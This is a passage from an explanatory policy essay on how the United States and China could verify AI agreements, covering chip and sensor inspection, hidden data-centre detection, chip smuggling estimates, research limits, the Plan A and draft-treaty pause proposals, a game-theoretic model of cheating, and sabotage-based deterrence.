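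A trustworthy design doesn't help if the factory secretly changes it. Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of both sides watch production, assign finished devices to customers at random, and thoroughly test perhaps one device in every thousand, taking some apart. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, these tests would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them, but with 100 the chance would be about 10 percent. Testing at this rate may be enough to deter a secret training programme that needs thousands of altered devices, but someone might need only one altered device to steal a model.

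Separate sensors have a better chance of passing the test that Nvidia faced. Baker and colleagues recommend that both countries use the same devices, keep them as simple as possible, publish the designs and take apart random samples. The countries could also keep the devices off the internet and have inspectors read them on site. A Chinese engineer can understand a coil that measures current and see that it cannot switch off a chip. The electronics that record and analyse its readings would need more scrutiny, but still much less than an AI chip with billions of transistors. However, the coil also reveals less.

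### What governments could use now

By late 2026 researchers had tested several parts of such a system, but nobody had built a complete one that two hostile governments could use. In May more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss Confidential Computing, re-running, sensors and related methods, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the AI safety group FAR.AI. In November a team of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. It describes some of the available methods as more mature than others, and all of them as needing more research and testing.

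One of the newer tools is a cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a system for this called FlashProve. A company commits to a particular model and then proves that each response came from it. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help to check rules on the pace of AI development. They are useful between rivals because a government can check the mathematics itself without trusting the company. But a proof covers only the answers that come with it, so inspectors would still need compute accounting to find out whether the same data centre was doing anything else.

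Methods like FlashProve and Kimpson's sensor suit an agreement that lets monitored chips run approved models but not train new ones. Lui (2026) warns in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* against putting most of the technical and political effort into that kind of agreement. Checking whether training follows agreed limits is probably harder, but it would let some training continue, and governments may be unwilling to stop all of it.

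Physical inspection is ready now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), though it takes many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest audits in the literature would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests of hardware and constant monitoring for deception, but the researchers who proposed them call them "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

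Scher and Thiergart argued in 2024 that most of the methods needed years of research, but that governments could often make up for missing technology by allowing more physical access. That is true, but governments would have to allow the most access when they have the least protection for their secrets. David (in Somerville), a writer who disclaims expertise, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. Reopening them would be worth a great deal of money, so both governments have a commercial reason to pay for the research even if they care little about arms control.

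### How governments could abuse the system

A system that can check AI chips may also be able to control them. Some proposals would make a chip slow down or stop unless it regularly received a new licence. This would enforce an agreement automatically, but in a crisis, whoever issued the licences could also shut down the chips used in a rival's hospitals, banks or military planning. Such chips would have the remote shut-off that China feared was in the H20.

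Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce this danger, though a government with a veto could use it to protect its own violations. Baker and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which the inspected state issues its own licences and the inspecting state can only see that it has done so. The inspecting state would learn of suspicious activity but could not stop it. For two countries that might go to war over Taiwan, this seems much easier to accept than giving the other the power to order a shutdown.

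Governments could also use the system to spy on their own people. Records of how a company used its chips may include what its customters typed, and a government that could search them would have a powerful surveillance tool. Baker and colleagues would reduce this risk by limiting checks to very large users of compute and keeping the records in sealed systems. They also decline to recommend work on better lie detectors, which might make interviews more reliable but would be easy to abuse.

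Inspectors might use interviews to recruit spies or extract commercial secrets. If the two sides agree beforehand on which questions are permitted, employees can tell their government when an interviewer asks anything else. But a government that asks employees to report on their interviews may also learn which of them gave inspectors information.

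## Finding hidden chips and hidden research

Most of the technical checks in the previous section work only on computers that a government has declared. A government that wanted to cheat could declare nearly all its data centres, let inspectors into them, and train a forbidden model somewhere else. The inspection reports would all be accurate but would miss the forbidden model. Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme in a similar way, in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting.

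A country could also hide chips inside a declared data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit these sites during construction, as they do with nuclear plants, to make sure that nobody builds a secret room for extra chips.

### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks. Inspectors have to keep monitored chips compliant, bring every new chip under monitoring, and find existing chips that someone has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight published proposals by task and found that most of the effort had gone into the first task.

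The first two tasks have a crude fallback. If the instruments in a monitored data centre can't show what the chips are doing, inspectors can have the power cut and check that it stays off. If governments lose track of new chips, they can stop production, because only a handful of factories make the best ones. Both steps would work, but they would be very expensive. The third task has no such fallback, because governments can't shut down a data centre they haven't found.

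Finding hidden chips also gets harder as dangerous models need fewer of them. A smaller site gives fewer signs of what it is, and more ordinary buildings look like it. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the third task to fail first. If the second task succeeded completely, inspectors would have to do the third only once, when the agreement began, because no new chips could reach a hidden site afterwards.

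The analysis covers technical feasibility but not how the United States and China would each check that the other was carrying out these tasks at home. That may be the hardest part for two governments that distrust each other. Even a careful Chinese count of Chinese chips would not reassure Washington.

### Counting the world's chips

The search would start from a count of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million "H100-equivalents" and traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, so a newer chip may count as several.

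Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to smaller cloud companies, research organisations and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. *Additional research for Plan A*, a supplement to a proposal by the AI Futures Project, had a median estimate of 1.5 million for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of detection.

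The count is least useful for China's computing power, which a US–China agreement would especially need to track. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies, which it names, own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, but it groups all Chinese customers, with about 5 percent, into a single category. Estimates of China's total also vary with what they include. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by adding up the work that Chinese companies do, while a colleague's count of chips, smuggling and rented foreign computing gave 2.7 million. If China declared 1.5 million, American analysts could not tell from these figures whether it was hiding anything.

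Honest mistakes in counting chips can be as large as the hidden stocks inspectors are looking for. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), an accounting error involving the cloud company Oracle added about a million H100-equivalents to the count of chips with no named owner. Epoch AI corrected the error in April. A mistrustful government that found such a discrepancy in its rival's declaration might act before the rival could correct it.

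Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had identified facilities holding 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a share of 46 percent as of 3 December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. A small group working mostly from public sources has therefore located perhaps half the total, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But most of these sites weren't hidden, because they are in the United States, where companies announce their data centres and local governments publish the permits.

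### What satellites can detect

Cooling equipment is the main sign that a building is a data centre. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that normally serve much bigger buildings. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is suspicious because, in the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

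At a tenth of that size, a data centre can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket. A data centre with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

How much this matters depends on the limit the agreement sets. Four of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations, from 10²⁴ in the strictest to 10²⁷ in the loosest. The times below assume that each chip achieves 40 percent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, as in the previous section's accounting example.

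| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 9½ months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Towers or large chillers | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 9½ months | 790 years |

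A single site small enough to avoid detection by satellite would take many years to exceed the loosest limit, but a shipping container of chips could exceed the strictest in less than ten months. Governments that were more worried about AI might choose a strict limit, which would make it much harder for them to tell whether anyone was complying.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from one test of a program that searches satellite images for data centres. The program found every site in its sample above that size, but the sample included only four smaller sites, and it missed them all. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites. Larger ones can also escape notice. Epoch AI points out that Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling fans outside, though it expects this design to become less practical as chips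 run hotter.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows how much satellites can reveal about a site that analysts already know. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of an estimated 81,000 H100 chips and uses 170 megawatts. Images show workers clearing the land in October 2023. Analysts used blurred fan blades, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside to work out when each building began operating. They also used company statements and a local government announcement, which a secret project would not provide.

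Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. A government might put its chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater sites big enough to train leading models, and that nobody had seriously studied how easy they would be to detect.

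### Looking for the electricity

AI chips run day and night, so a data centre's electricity use is high and unusually steady, which could help governments find hidden ones. Electricity records are less sensitive than most intelligence, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, so governments could share them more readily. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines. A site can also avoid the grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce at least that much.

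A cheat could also spread its chips among factories that already use a lot of power. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers hidden groups of 16 to 2,048 chips. The largest group would use 3.3 megawatts, and the paper estimates that fewer than a thousand sites use enough power to keep that below a fifth of their consumption. The cheat could hide smaller groups in many more places, but would then need more of them for a training run.

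Splitting hidden chips into more groups makes each group harder to notice but gives inspectors more chances to find one. If a government hides ten groups among 1,000 factories, inspectors who visit 200 factories at random have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one group. With only one group, the chance would be 20 percent. Either chance may be high enough to deter a cautious government but too low to deter a reckless one. The paper argues that inspectors should set their target for the chance of detection according to how the potential cheat sees the risk.

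The inspectors would need access to 200 smelters, chemical works and steel mills that have nothing to do with AI. American companies objected strongly when two Russian delegations visited Pfizer. Some of the best hiding places would be military bases. A government might refuse entry to a base to protect a secret radar, and its rival might conclude that the base held chips.

### The chip supply chain

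Tracking chips from the factory would avoid much of this searching. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print these chips' finest features, and two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the fast memory. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre.

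None of these companies is Chinese. Washington already has considerable influence over where their products go, while Beijing would have to trust the reported count of chips sent to American companies or send its own inspectors. The most important factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, so Taiwan would find it hard to accept Chinese inspectors there. An international team might be the only workable choice.

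China's own chip production is a second gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, too little to threaten the American lead in computing power, but it matters to an inspector because it would fill 88 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Nobody outside China can follow those chips from the factory.

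Inspectors may be able to check Chinese chip production by tracking memory. Huawei's output depends on how much fast memory it can get, and Epoch AI based its estimate of that output on the possible sources of memory, including an old stockpile from Samsung, smuggled parts and Chinese factories. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Inspectors at the Chinese memory factories could therefore estimate the maximum number of chips, provided no memory was being smuggled in.

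Smuggling has already put many chips beyond any official count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The rest depends on Epoch AI's central guess that investigators detect a quarter of smuggling, which is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

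There is good evidence of large-scale smuggling, though the total is uncertain. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. Company names can also be misleading. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that both companies had Chinese owners.

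American export controls created this market, and they would also discourage Chinese companies from declaring their smuggled chips. A company that did so could expose its suppliers to prosecution in the United States and lose any hope of replacements. Beijing might not know where all the chips were, so even an honest Chinese declaration could be wrong by hundreds of thousands. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date, which would anger members of Congress who had spent years trying to stop the smuggling.

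### Limits on research

The number of chips a cheat needs also depends on algorithms. Better algorithms cut the computing needed to train an equally capable model by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, depending on the estimate. At the slower rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in about two years and 100 in a little over six. At the faster rate, it would need 10,000 in seven months and 100 in 20 months. An agreement that limited only chips might therefore become impossible to verify within a few years, even if nobody broke it.

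For this reason, some proposals would also restrict research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check compliance with such restrictions and leaves open which research they should ban. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to be able to halt the development of superintelligence.

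Tracking chips would not help much in finding forbidden research. About half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Even the draft treaty mentioned above, the strictest of the eight proposals, would begin monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s.

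However, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which ones are useful. Scher therefore suggests having inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters. If a secret team invents a better training method on a few hidden chips and then uses it in a declared data centre, the inspectors will see a technique that nobody has published and ask where it came from. To avoid this, the team would have to do its large training runs in secret too, which brings back the problem of hidden data centres.

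The paper lists 28 measures, five of which it does not consider verification in the usual sense. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find secret projects. A reasonable estimate is that there are only tens of thousands of leading researchers, so governments could interview many of them. International judges could issue search warrants. At known AI companies, an AI system could read all the code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors could also work at these companies full time, as American nuclear regulators have at power plants since 1978.

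Some of these measures depend on a government that wants to enforce the rules. A search warrant or a sting operation might catch a company that was disobeying Beijing, but it would not work well against Beijing's own secret project. No government has ever used its right under the chemical weapons treaty to demand a short-notice inspection. Potential whistleblowers may stay silent, as Biopreparat's staff did for years. Both governments would also have to trust the AI system that reads companies' code.

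Scher concedes that secret data centres are the most difficult problem and that the measures for declared chips can't solve it. Automation will make secret projects harder to detect. As long as a project needs skilled people, one of them may talk or a rival may notice that they have disappeared from public life. Once AI systems can do the research, a project will need only chips and a capable model, so there will be no researchers to talk or be missed. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative and is unsure how easily governments could verify the restrictions.

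Compulsory interviews, reviews of papers before publication and software that monitors researchers' computers would also help any government that wanted to silence its scientists. Scher acknowledges the danger of political repression. The Chinese authorities already have much of this power, and an agreement might give them an international excuse to use it.

### The closing window

Barnett, a colleague of Scher's, argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. The paper describes 15 developments that could cause this. For example, chips may spread too widely to track, training may move to many small sites, or algorithms may improve until a dangerous model needs only a few chips. A company may also train a dangerous model before any agreement exists.

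Barnett considers that last development almost impossible to reverse. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and the weights of the largest open models fit on a one-terabyte drive. Developers make many copies during ordinary training. A government that deleted every copy could not prove it, so its rival would have to assume that one survived.

By contrast, Barnett considers states' refusal to accept inspection reversible. Leaders who reject inspectors today may admit them after a frightening accident. If this is right, mistrust does lasting damage through delay. Washington and Beijing could become much friendlier in 2030 and want an agreement, but no longer be able to verify compliance with it.

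Barnett argues that governments should act early because they may notice a point of no return only after passing it. Barnett says that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or how to recognise a model that is too dangerous. The argument includes no date, and with algorithms improving at anywhere from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, the window for acting could stay open for a long time or could have closed already. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes one that can substantially help to build a dangerous successor. AI companies already use their models in research, but the plan assumes that existing models are safe enough to keep running.

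Training spread over separate sites is a more distant threat than some others. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful run of this kind had reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model. That leaves some time to address the threat, though leading companies continue to publish better methods for such training.

Barnett also sets a high standard by making restraint depend on near certainty that nobody is training a dangerous model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example at the beginning, a one-in-three chance of detection could deter a rival. A system that missed some small sites might therefore still persuade both governments to hold back. It would also slow a cheat, who would have to work with few chips and a small staff. This argument is weaker if one secret model could give its owner a permanent advantage, because the cheat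 might then accept a high risk of detection and the other side might have no time to respond.

Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that deeply mistrustful governments can accept intrusive inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union did accept it, but only after Soviet policy had changed, and satellites could already count most of the missile silos. The treaties are therefore poor evidence that inspectors could find something as small as a shipping container.

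Barnett wants governments to act now to stop chip smuggling, require new chips to report their location in order to function, and keep chip-making machines out of countries unlikely to join a future agreement. Each step would make later verification easier, but this is the most awkward part of the plan because the steps would look to Beijing much like the American controls it already resents. The location reports also resemble the hidden function that China's regulator suspected in Nvidia's H20. If China responded by building up its own chip industry faster, the supply chain would become less concentrated, which is one of the developments Barnett fears.

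Barnett also suggests that the two governments could tell each other where their major AI data centres are, which carries less of this risk. Satellites could confirm most of the list, and the locations of sites like Horinger are already public, so neither side would give away much. If a large unlisted site were discovered later, the government that left it out would be expected to explain why, even if there were still no limit on what either country could build.

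## Proposals for a verified pause between the two countries

Some proposals go much further than disclosing data centre locations to a rival. They would have the United States and China stop improving their best AI models for years and let each other verify the pause. Neither government has endorsed any of these proposals, but they are still a good test of how far an agreement's design can make up for mistrust, because they are designed on the assumption that each side would cheat if it could.

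### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American research group, published a plan in the form of a story. Its announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story the United States makes wise choices, while China behaves as it probably would in reality. In this scenario, a deal between them would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments reach their agreement in 2029. In Gan's summary, they pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, developers train models only in audited clusters, and researchers publish their methods.

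In the plan, as contributor Scott Alexander describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may enter. The plan's researchers expect to find 98.5 percent of all chips this way. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, all training of new models stops at first, and the countries would probably enforce this by verifying that chips run only finished models. Training resumes after long negotiations, under a limit on model ability that both countries raise together.

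In an interview written up by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, describes an arrangement with no world regulator, in which each government regulates its own companies while the other watches. He expects the first monitoring equipment to cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment to add at most 1 percent to the price of a new data centre. He compares the arrangement to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs planned together constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project.

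On this account, China would sign a verified pause agreement because it is behind the United States in AI. It would prefer an enforced tie to second place, and it has more to fear the further ahead the United States gets. The United States would sign because slowing down alone would help China.

Alexander argues for planning the end of a pause before it begins, mainly because agreements between rivals tend not to last, and a race that resumes after a collapse would be worse than a restart both sides had prepared for. The 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors miss could also eventually produce a dangerous AI, though the plan's researchers put that more than a decade away. This hidden share can do more as chips and algorithms improve. If nobody has worked out by 2040 how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, the plan allows the pause to continue.

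Kokotajlo and his colleagues give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. The journalist Timothy Lee, quoted in TheZvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds the scenario implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. Anyone who agrees with Lee has little reason to accept sacrifices on this scale.

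### A stricter treaty

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Scher and Barnett, propose an earlier and longer pause. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Developers could keep running existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

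A developer would need permission to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. It would have to submit its code and data beforehand and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, would then each have to agree in writing. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, governments would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. They would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

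A technical body would coordinate the inspections under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto what the technical body does. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. For Taiwan, the draft suggests copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections there. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

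| | Plan A | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Development beyond the level of top human experts | Training above 10²⁴ operations |
| For how long | Five years from 2035, or longer if needed | Until it is safe to continue, perhaps decades |
| Research | Companies publish it | Governments ban work that leads towards superintelligence |
| Who is in charge | Each government, with the other auditing | A council of the United States and China |
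| Response to a violation | Destroying data centres built since the deal | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |

The plans disagree most about research. Plan A makes it public so that neither side has to wonder what the other is working on. The draft bans much of it because better algorithms steadily reduce the number of chips needed to cheat. Publication builds more trust, but it lets anyone with hidden chips use everyone's best ideas. A ban keeps those ideas from spreading, but governments would struggle to verify compliance.

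Nate Soares, the institute's president, doubts that Plan A would work. He expects people who use AI to solve AI safety to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. But he thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down. Supporters of Plan A reply that a full shutdown would probably collapse within a decade or so. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends partly on how long Washington and Beijing could keep any agreement.

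### The shrinking response window

Gan, an economist, tries to work out how long that might be. The model has a leader and a follower. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has already discovered. When the leader stops, the follower goes on catching up, but more and more slowly, because there is less left to pick up. If the follower's own research closes a fixed amount a of the gap G each month, and copying closes a fixed fraction δ of whatever gap remains, the follower draws level after

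T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a) months.

A follower that is six months behind and owes about 80 percent of its progress to copying needs 12 months to catch up. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because if Chinese progress depends largely on copying American progress, slowing American progress would also slow China's.

The formula assumes that the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. In Gan's full model it speeds up, because both countries go on installing chips during the pause. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed doubles each time compute quadruples, so research speed doubles every year. A secret programme that begins later therefore starts from the same place but moves faster. If the follower starts one at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position.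 If it starts after a year of honest compliance, it needs 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74. The leader's response window is then less than half as long as it was at the beginning, although its visible advantage hasn't changed.

Gan then asks whether each country would rather comply. A mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each of them and a race 1.0. A country that advances secretly while its rival waits gets 3.2, and the one that waits gets 0.6. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in a race. With a chance q of discovery in time, cheating is worth

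q + 3.2(1 − q) = 3.2 − 2.2q,

which is no better than complying once q reaches 32 percent. That is close to the one-third in the simple example at the start.

Discoveries arrive at random, averaging m per month, so the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32 percent, m times w must be at least 0.383, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a pause compared with a race. So m can't exceed 0.0556, and the window can't be shorter than 6.89 months. The follower's window falls below that in month 18.9. Enough monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but it would cost more than the pause is worth.

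| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never begins |

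Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both countries, so each is less tempted to cheat and more willing to pay for monitoring. Cheaper monitoring helps most. The pause in the example is due to end after 36 months, and from month 31.8 a country that cheated could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds for as long as a country could gain by cheating.

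The last row shows that an agreement is harder to reach between close rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader relies on its own research, which doesn't slow as the gap closes. It catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement can start at the costs assumed in the example, but one could at half those costs.

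Moscow and Washington turned to arms control after the American nuclear lead had largely gone, and China has refused limits that would preserve its inferiority. If that history is a guide, China may be more willing to negotiate an AI pause when the American lead is small. But in Gan's model a clear lead makes a pause easier to keep, because the leader has longer to react. A pause agreed when the lead is small could therefore leave less time to detect cheating.

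### How much the dates mean

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the payoffs. Month 18.9 follows from numbers chosen for illustration and is not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. Unlike that figure, the finding that the window shrinks while compute grows holds when the numbers change.

The model also counts monitoring only as an expense. It leaves out the problem that Coe and Vaynman consider decisive, which is that inspectors may learn things their government can use in an attack. Including this problem would probably bring the dates forward, and it might rule out an agreement, since doubling the cost of monitoring is enough to do so. The model also assumes that discoveries are always true and public, whereas real inspectors would raise false alarms and intelligence agencies would keep some evidence secret.

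Another assumption, which works in the opposite direction, is that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because its owner could use it to cripple the other side's programme. The clock matters only if this is true. A follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of ability first, in month 39.6, so the cheating isn't decisive if winning means finishing first.

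Plan A's pause would last 60 months, much longer than any in the table, but compute would grow more slowly than in Gan's example, where it quadruples every year. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, quotes figures from the plan that imply growth of 25 to 100 percent a year from 2034 to 2040. The clock would therefore run more slowly, but nobody has published a calculation of whether it would run slowly enough for a pause of that length.

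The two governments could also stop building chip factories and data centres, an option Davidson leans towards. AI would then improve slowly through better software, and a country that cheated would have less hardware to exploit. He admits that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that adding chips is probably a safer way to make AI more capable, since developers can use large models whose written reasoning people can follow. But he thinks governments should start with software, because they can build more data centres later but would find it very hard to tear them down.

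Deterrence is also a low standard. With a 32 percent chance of detection, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, or about three and a half times the most that either country would pay for.

### Whether a pause rewards the less honest country

Many opponents of a pause think only one side would keep it. They argue that the United States would stop, because employees of American companies talk to journalists and American courts enforce the law, while China would carry on because its state laboratories face neither constraint. A Chinese official can make a similar argument about the United States, which has far more chips and large secret programmes of its own. The draft treaty assumes that each government will suspect the other of hiding chips, so it doesn't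 rely on voluntary declarations.

Supporters of a verified pause reply that a dishonest country would also have an advantage in a race, where nobody carries out inspections. Under a verified pause, a country that cheated would have only the chips it had managed to hide. Kokotajlo argues that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with projects working in the open.

That reply is stronger before the pause than during it. Until 2035 the open projects in Plan A continue to advance, and a cheat with a tiny share of the world's chips falls further behind. During the pause the open projects stop, and the cheat can catch up. The draft treaty is more vulnerable to cheating because it stops everyone at the outset and at a low level. If inspectors missed 1.5 percent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted, about 300,000 would remain hidden. Running together, they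 could pass the treaty's limit in under three hours. A model of that size wouldn't be a superintelligence, but inspectors would need to find almost every chip to enforce the treaty, and satellites miss small sites.

The objection holds for violations that go undetected or unanswered. It is much less convincing for a large programme, which needs many chips and staff and gives the other side months to notice.

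A pause could also favour China even if neither country cheated. In figures Forethought cites from Plan A, the United States has 80 percent of the world's compute before the deal and China has 8 percent. By 2040 the shares are 35 and 20 percent, and every company has published its algorithms. If the agreement then broke down, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is today. By Gan's reasoning, more equal compute would leave less time to catch a cheat. The draft treaty likewise concedes that the United States would give up its lead.

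Both plans accept this as necessary for agreement. China has a reason to sign because it would gain, and it would have less reason if it had already caught up. The United States would therefore have to give up part of its lead while it still had one, which is the step American officials have been least willing to take. Davidson worries about China dominating the world but still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of AI takeover more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance.

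### Deterrence by sabotage

Others would rely on threats instead of a pause treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an idea from 2025, a state that tried to win sole control through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They might hack the project or, if that failed, bomb its data centres. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because neither would survive. Supporters say MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

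MAIM is attractive to governments that distrust each other because it requires neither a signed agreement nor foreign access to laboratories. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the commentator TheZvi calls it a "highly not crazy proposal" if its assumptions hold, but points out that several of them must hold for MAIM to be both necessary and sufficient.

Some of those assumptions are doubtful. Like inspectors, a government must notice a dangerous project before it succeeds, but it must do so without inspections. Both sides must also know what would provoke an attack. A training run that could lead to superintelligence is harder to recognise than a missile launch, because it may look like a run for an ordinary commercial product. If the threshold for an attack is vague, a government may bomb a harmless data centre, and its rival may treat the attack as the start of a war.

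The threat also gives each side a reason to bury its data centres or split them up, which would make a later agreement harder to verify. This is an example of the security dilemma. The threat may also stop working, since new technology can make deterrence temporary, a point Gan takes from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025).

Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree to let each other destroy or disable their computing power, an arrangement called "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. According to the interview summary *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a rival could destroy them there without bloodshed and without starting a world war. American chips would also stop unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from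 China, and Chinese chips would need messages from the United States. China's regulator feared a remote off switch of this kind when it questioned Nvidia in 2025, but under Plan A both countries would have one by agreement.

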